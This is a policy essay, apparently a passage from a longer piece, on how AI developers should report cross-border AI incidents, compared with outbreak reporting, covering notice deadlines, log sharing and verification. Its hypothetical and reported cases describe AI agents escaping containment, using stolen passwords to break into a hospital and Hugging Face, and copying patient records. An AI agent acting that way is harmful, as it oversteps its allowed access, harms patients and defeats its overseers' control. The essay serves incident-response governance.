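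Both papers are about the warning. Other writers have linked AI's benefits to safety duties, which is closer to the bargain over samples. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis say countries could share resources, access and profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, sees sharing as a way to bring in countries that don't develop the leading models. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States give allies monitored access to its most advanced models in exchange for steps against proliferation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would set safety standards and spread the benefits of AI. None of these trades would have to delay a warning, as long as the duty to warn isn't part of the trade.

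The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) already puts benefits in Article VII and the reporting of dangers in Article VIII. Neither article mentions the other, so a state that felt cheated over benefits could try to argue that the two obligations depend on each other. The wording would also annoy the governments that complained about the Pandemic Agreement, because each state "agrees to report" dangers but only undertakes to "collaborate in good-faith" on benefits.

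### Matching the parts

The table extends the comparison to sequences, samples and benefits, where it becomes more speculative. Signs of compromise are traces that let a network's owner recognise an intrusion, such as the addresses an agent connected from, the accounts it used and the files it left behind.

| Outbreak | AI incident | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak report | Incident notice | Closely. Both can be short, and both are useful before anyone knows the cause. |
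| Gene sequence | Logs and signs of compromise | Partly. Both help others detect the threat, but logs also contain private material. |
| Sample | Access to the model, or its weights | Partly. Investigators can run tests on both, and a copy in the wrong hands is dangerous. |
| Vaccines, drugs and money | Technical help, security patches, access to advanced models | Loosely. The help goes to the victim, who is usually not the one reporting. |

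The last row matters most for the bargaining. A country that reports an outbreak gives information and hopes to get vaccines. After an AI incident, the developer gives the information and would like a promise not to sue, or silence, in return. The victim's government could also bargain, offering its own records of the intrusion in exchange for early access to unreleased models, which Britain and the United States already have for testing.

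A government can settle incident response separately from access to models. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore in October 2026 that covers incident response but gives the country no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

### What the recipient needs to know now

The unconditional part could be limited to what the recipient must know now to protect itself. Information that only helps to explain the incident or assign blame can wait until terms are agreed.

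The July breach of Hugging Face suggests that people may need little information to protect themselves. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check recent activity on their accounts. Users could do both without seeing OpenAI's logs.

| Item | Does the recipient need it now? | When the developer hands it over |
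|---|---|---|
| When the AI system got in, and to which machines | Yes | In the notice |
| Whether it is still active, and who can stop it | Yes | In the notice |
| Signs of compromise | Yes | In the notice |
| The security weakness it used | Yes, if the recipient has to fix it | In the notice to the victim and the software's maker; to the public after the repair |
| Log lines about the recipient's own systems | Usually | Soon after the notice |
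| Other prompts and the model's written reasoning | Rarely | On agreed terms |
| Access to the model for testing | No | On agreed terms |
| Weights | No | Never as part of the warning |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, similarly separate what a report should contain, what a developer should keep for investigators who ask, and what investigators should see only through secure access. They would put more in the report, including the exact version of the model and some of its settings, because they want to find the cause. A hospital can change its passwords without knowing the settings, so the first notice doesn't have to wait for them.

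Logs fall between the two categories, and how to treat them is disputed. An agent's log can include a user's private instructions, the web pages the agent read, its reasoning and every action it took. Some of this passes the test. If the log shows that the agent copied a hospital's patient files to a particular server, the hospital needs that line. If it shows that the agent also found a password for a second hospital, that hospital needs to know too. A workable rule would cover everything the agent did on the recipient's systems, took from them or planned against them. The developer would still choose which lines to share, and the recipient couldn't tell what the developer had left out.

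Weights fail the test for two reasons. A hospital cannot use them to find an intruder or close a gap in its security, and a copy creates a new hazard because whoever holds it may be able to remove the model's safeguards. But other companies and governments need to know at once when weights are stolen, which is presumably why Gomez and colleagues put theft among their immediate triggers.

One weakness of the test is that recipients differ in their ability to use the same information. A bank's security team can use a list of suspicious addresses within minutes, while a rural clinic may have nobody who knows what to do with it. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, makes the same complaint about current laws, saying that "reporting is not response". The Government of Canada notes that under the IHR a country says what support it needs, whereas an AI developer should probably say what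 support it can give.

### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose a developer in country A is testing an agent that should stay inside a closed network. At 02:10 on a Monday (all times are in one time zone), the agent uses a stolen password to enter a hospital's appointment system in country B. By 05:00 it has copied 4,000 patient records to a rented server, and nobody at the hospital has noticed. The developer's monitoring flags odd traffic at 09:00 on Tuesday. By 14:00 the developer's staff have good reason to believe that the agent broke into the hospital, and the deadlines run from then.

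| Time | What the developer owes | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | It stops the agent, preserves every log, and phones the hospital if the danger continues. | None |
| By Wednesday 14:00 (24 hours) | It sends an incident notice to the hospital and to named contacts in both governments. The notice gives the time of the break-in, the machines and password involved, other signs of compromise, whether the agent has stopped, and a number that somebody answers day and night. | None. The hospital need not promise secrecy or give up any claim. |
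| By Friday 14:00 (72 hours) | It sends the log lines about the hospital's systems, the location of the copied records and any other targets it has found, and corrects mistakes in the notice. | None, though the developer first removes other people's personal data. |
| Within two weeks | It opens the full logs, and the same version of the model, to investigators at a secure site. | Standard terms that the developer and both governments accepted before the incident |
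| Later | It answers claims for compensation, and any requests for wider access to its models. | Whatever the parties negotiate |

The hospital can change the password about 37 hours after the break-in if the developer sends the notice at 15:00 on Tuesday, or about 60 hours after it if the developer uses its full 24 hours. In both cases, almost 36 of those hours pass before the developer knows what its agent did.

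On Wednesday morning, before releasing any log lines, the developer's lawyers ask the hospital to promise not to sue. The hospital refuses. Country B's health ministry says it will hand over the hospital's own records only if its security staff get free use of the developer's best model. If the warning depended on the bargain, the hospital might not learn for weeks where its patients' records had gone. If the law separates the two, the hospital has the location by Friday, however long the negotiations last.

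Prompt notice also helps a hospital avoid shutting down more than it needs to. In the WannaCry attack of 2017, software that locked computers and demanded a ransom infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reports that some British hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because they "had not received central advice early enough". A hospital that knows which machines the agent reached can isolate them and keep the rest running.

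Developers are likely to resist rules on when the deadline starts. In October 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the company contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, and he committed to no deadline. Becoming confident can take a long time. The company found the Medicare access during a review of 50 petabytes of data, then told Australia by emailing a public mailbox. Lehane acknowledged that the company should have been much faster. He also said that some governments want a deep analysis and others want to know "as soon as we know". Two messages, at 24 and 72 hours, would partly satisfy both.

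Early notices will contain mistakes, and a developer that expects punishment for them will wait until it is sure. Even Hugging Face, the victim, had to revise its account in July. It clarified that the cloud company Modal had not been breached, and that the agent had used an access point one of Modal's customers had left unsecured, according to Fortune (2026). The rules should therefore let a developer correct its notice without penalty.

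National rules don't yet offer a common model for such deadlines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents, with deadlines too different to compare. South Korea's guidance for financial firms sets the earliest trigger, requiring a report when there is only a concern that an incident may occur.

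### Where the parallel with outbreaks fails

A government that reports an outbreak has usually not caused it, whereas the developer in the example has broken into a hospital. So although it is reasonable to compensate a country for unjustified travel bans, it is not reasonable to pay a company for the embarrassment of its own break-in. The company could instead be assured that it won't be punished for reporting, while the hospital keeps its right to sue over the harm. India's guidelines for a national AI incident database move in this direction by separating reporting from any threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*. This separation is easiest to defend for near misses. If patients have died, an assurance that also covered the harm would be far too generous.

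Companies also hold most of the evidence, so the planned channel between the United States and China depends on what they tell their own governments. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, finds gaps on both sides. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but doesn't require them to notify regulators. In China, many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that have no authority to demand access to companies' most advanced models or internal logs. A treaty would therefore need to require companies to report incidents to governments and victims, and governments to report them to each other.

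It may not be obvious which company owes the notice. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the EU's draft guidance assumes a single system at fault, although agents from several companies may cause harm together. This is fairly easy to settle under the protective test, because any company that knows something the victim needs should pass it on. The companies can argue about fault afterwards. The victim may get two notices about one break-in, but that is a much smaller problem than getting none.

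In an outbreak, the country with the first patients may hold the reports, the sequences and the samples. After a break-in, the evidence is split. The developer has the model and a record of what the agent tried to do, and the hospital has a record of what happened on its machines. Either can withhold its part. If the hospital's logs show a connection to a second hospital that the developer doesn't know about, the developer cannot warn anybody there. So the unconditional duty has to apply to both, and the health ministry in the example would be as wrong to withhold the connection to the second hospital as the developer would be to withhold the location of the records.

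Logs are also more sensitive than anything in an outbreak report, which can give the number of patients without naming them. The agent's log may contain 4,000 patients' records. The hospital already has those records, but passing the log to a foreign investigator would disclose them to someone new. The log may also reveal how the developer builds its product, so removing patients' names won't satisfy a developer that fears rivals will copy it. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report and keeping complete ones for investigators.

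Preserving the logs can be difficult. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) mentions a Google setting that keeps logs for only 72 hours. In the example, such a log would be deleted at 02:10 on Thursday, almost 36 hours before the second message is due. Ezell and colleagues give 30 days as Anthropic's default retention period for inputs and outputs, and some customers arrange for no storage at all. Preserving logs discloses nothing, so a duty to preserve them from the first suspicion of an incident can be unconditional even where the duty to hand them over has conditions.

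Unlike a health ministry, a developer can often switch the threat off by stopping an agent or withdrawing a model, and it should state in the notice whether it has done so. Miotti's draft treaty would have governments prepare and test plans for withdrawing access. TIME reported a proposal by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, for British emergency powers to restrict public access to AI models and compel companies to share information. But withdrawal hurts everyone who depends on the model, perhaps including other hospitals. It also fails once outsiders have the weights. A stolen model running on a stranger's computers is much more like a virus, and the developer can only warn people about it.

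Some harms from AI have no identifiable start, so a 24-hour reporting deadline makes no sense for them. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The closest comparison is a disease that is always present in a population. The researchers propose monitoring the usual rate and raising the alarm when it changes abnormally, though developers would first have to agree on what to count.

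### How to verify a notice without the logs

The most serious objection to this arrangement is that the hospital cannot verify a notice that comes without logs. It would have to trust the company whose agent broke in, and that company has a strong reason to understate the damage. The company might report 400 copied records when its agent had copied 4,000.

The objection is only partly right. The hospital can search its own records for the reported addresses and the stolen password within hours, and it loses little by changing a password on an unverified warning. But it does need to know that the warning is genuine, because a criminal could send a false one to frighten a hospital into shutting down. Each side could solve most of that problem by registering named contacts in advance rather than relying on email to a public mailbox.

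The hospital can't check whether the developer has left something out, such as other things the agent took or other hospitals it targeted. Somebody independent has to read the developer's logs to find out. Giving them access can be a separate duty with terms fixed in advance, much as the IHR have separate articles on notification and verification. The terms would have to settle who investigates, which logs they may read, how they protect secrets and how soon they start.

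The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why a developer shouldn't set the terms of an inquiry after an incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That may have been reasonable, since the key events fell in that week. But an inquiry with those limits could not have found the Medicare access of 18 June. Standard terms could let investigators follow the evidence beyond the initial dates.

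Chatham House suggests that the UN Office on Digital and Emerging Technology could prepare protocols for cross-border AI incidents before a crisis. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Such a body might also hold the list of approved investigators.

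Developers might still stall, or lobby for terms so weak that an investigation finds nothing. They might also delay the first notice by arguing that nobody has verified the incident, so the 24-hour deadline has to apply whether or not an investigation has begun. If a developer has not opened its logs after two weeks, the hospital should be able to assume that the agent copied every record it could reach, warn all those patients, and bill the developer.
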